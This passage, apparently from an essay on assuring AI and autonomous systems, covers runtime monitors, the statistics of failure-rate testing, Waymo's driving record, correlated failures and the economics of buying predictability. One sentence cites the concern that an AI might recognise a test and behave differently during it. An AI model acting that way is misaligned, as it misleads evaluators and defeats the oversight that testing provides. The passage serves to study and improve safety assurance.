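Runtime assurance would work even if there were a severe tradeoff between a complex controller's efficiency and its predictability, because only the monitor and the backup need to be predictable. The system would still lose some performance near the safety limit.

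### How much testing can show

If a system has no safe fallback, its record may be the best available evidence. When the probability of failure in each independent trial is *p*, the chance of passing *N* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This chance falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*N*, so *N* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. A thousand successful trials give a limit of about 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million successful trials.

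Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

A tradeoff that affected only exact predictability would not make it harder to estimate a system's failure rate by testing it on randomly drawn tasks. One system might fail at random 1% of the time on every task, while another always fails on the same 1% of tasks. If testers draw tasks at random and try each once, they need the same number of trials to estimate either failure rate.

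Very low failure rates are impractical to verify for other reasons. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in critical systems. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing can't establish such a rate for software before it is in use. By the rule above, the test would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A million copies could complete it in 125 days, but a million copies would then already be in operation. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that an observer who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate, then sees a system run for a given time without failing, should give it only about a 50% chance of running for that long again without failing.

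Redundancy can help get around this limit to the extent that components fail independently. If two independent components each fail once in 10,000 trials, they fail together only once in 100 million. Testers could establish each component's rate with about 30,000 trials without a failure, instead of the 300 million needed to test the pair directly. But if 1% of each component's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the pair fails about once in a million trials. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

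### Waymo's record

Driverless cars show both the value of testing and its limits. Waymo's cars have travelled well over 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reports that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. This is good evidence about injury crashes, but only in the places and conditions where the cars drove.

A driving record is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are rarer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A record of 100 million miles would be too short to show this, even with no fatal crashes.

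An injury rate also doesn't predict how the cars will behave at an unusual road closure. If a driverless car ignored the barriers and entered a stretch of motorway where people were repairing the surface, but nobody was hurt, the injury rate wouldn't change. To forecast this kind of behaviour, testers would have to count closures instead of miles. If the cars had handled 300 similar closures correctly, the upper limit on their failure rate would still be about 1%.

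New conditions can make an estimate far too optimistic. Suppose a system completes a million trips without failing, which gives a limit of three failures per million. If 2% of later trips are of a new kind and the system fails on a tenth of those, it will fail 2,000 times per million trips. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. They add that an AI might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Software updates cause a similar problem, because the old record may not apply to the new version.

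Copies of the same software also provide less evidence than the same number of independent systems would. A thousand cars that each drive for a thousand hours produce a million hours of experience. But if they all drive at the same time, and shared conditions such as the weather determine whether they all fail or all succeed, those hours amount to only a thousand independent trials. The limit on the failure rate is then three per thousand hours instead of three per million.

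Failures can also do more harm when they happen together, even if the average failure rate is the same. If each of a thousand cars breaks down on one day in a thousand, a city might have about one breakdown a day, or it might have none for years and then a thousand on the same morning. Only the first pattern is easy for the emergency services to handle.

### Paying for predictability

A buyer can also choose a slower system that is repeatable or easier to understand. This is worthwhile if the extra cost is lower than the expected loss it prevents. Let *c* be the extra cost per task, *L* the loss from a failure, *p* the ordinary system's probability of failure, and *q* the predictable system's. The buyer should pay if

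*c* < (*p* − *q*)*L*.

Suppose a bank pays 2 cents for each of a million answers a year, or $20,000 a year. Switching to repeatable software that is 34% slower might add $6,800 to that bill. Suppose also that an error has a 20% chance of costing the bank $50,000 unless engineers can reproduce and fix it. If the repeatable software lets them do so, it saves $10,000 on average and is worth buying. If the chance is 10%, the expected saving is $5,000 and the bank should keep the faster software.

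A far less efficient system can be a good choice when the possible loss is large enough. A model that is easy to understand but costs 100 times as much to run would add $1.98 million a year. If it reduced the annual risk of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 million a year. The bank might avoid most of the extra cost by using this model only for the riskiest tasks, provided it can identify them in advance. If those tasks make up 1% of the total, the annual bill rises by only $19,800.

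The probability of failure is the hardest number to estimate. By the 3/*N* rule, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to show that the annual risk is below 1%. For rare disasters, the decision therefore depends on judgement or on a model of how failures happen. If a loss would bankrupt a bank, the bank may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

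If the bank would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion loss and its customers the rest, the readable model would save the bank an expected $500,000. The bank would then have no financial reason to spend $1.98 million, although society as a whole would gain. Competition makes buyers even less willing to pay, because a bank that does may lose customers to cheaper rivals. A legal requirement for every bank, or liability for the full loss, would reduce this problem.

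A similar concern applies to guarantees for whole systems. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. It changed course partly because companies had openly released powerful models with dangerous uses sooner than it expected.

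The extra cost need not be permanent. The reply to Dickson points out that developers can reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems. If these cost $10 million to write and 20 systems use them, each system's share is $500,000. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, recommends using a powerful neural network to write verified programs instead of deploying the network itself. People would need to predict only the finished program's behavior, and the network would use no more computation once it had written the program. This approach would suit a firewall or a payment system much better than a task for which nobody can write a specification.

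| Strategy | Predictability needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the whole system | A bound on behaviour, plus a world model that connects behaviour to outcomes | The world model or the specification may leave out something important |
| Runtime assurance | A bound on what can happen before the next check, and a predictable backup controller | There may be no safe fallback, or the monitor may detect the danger too late |
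| Statistical testing | Statistical predictability in conditions like those of the test | Very rare failures, new conditions, and copies that fail together |
| Paying for predictability | Whichever kind prevents the loss, such as exact predictability for reproducing errors | Nobody can measure the probability of rare disasters well, and competitors may not pay |
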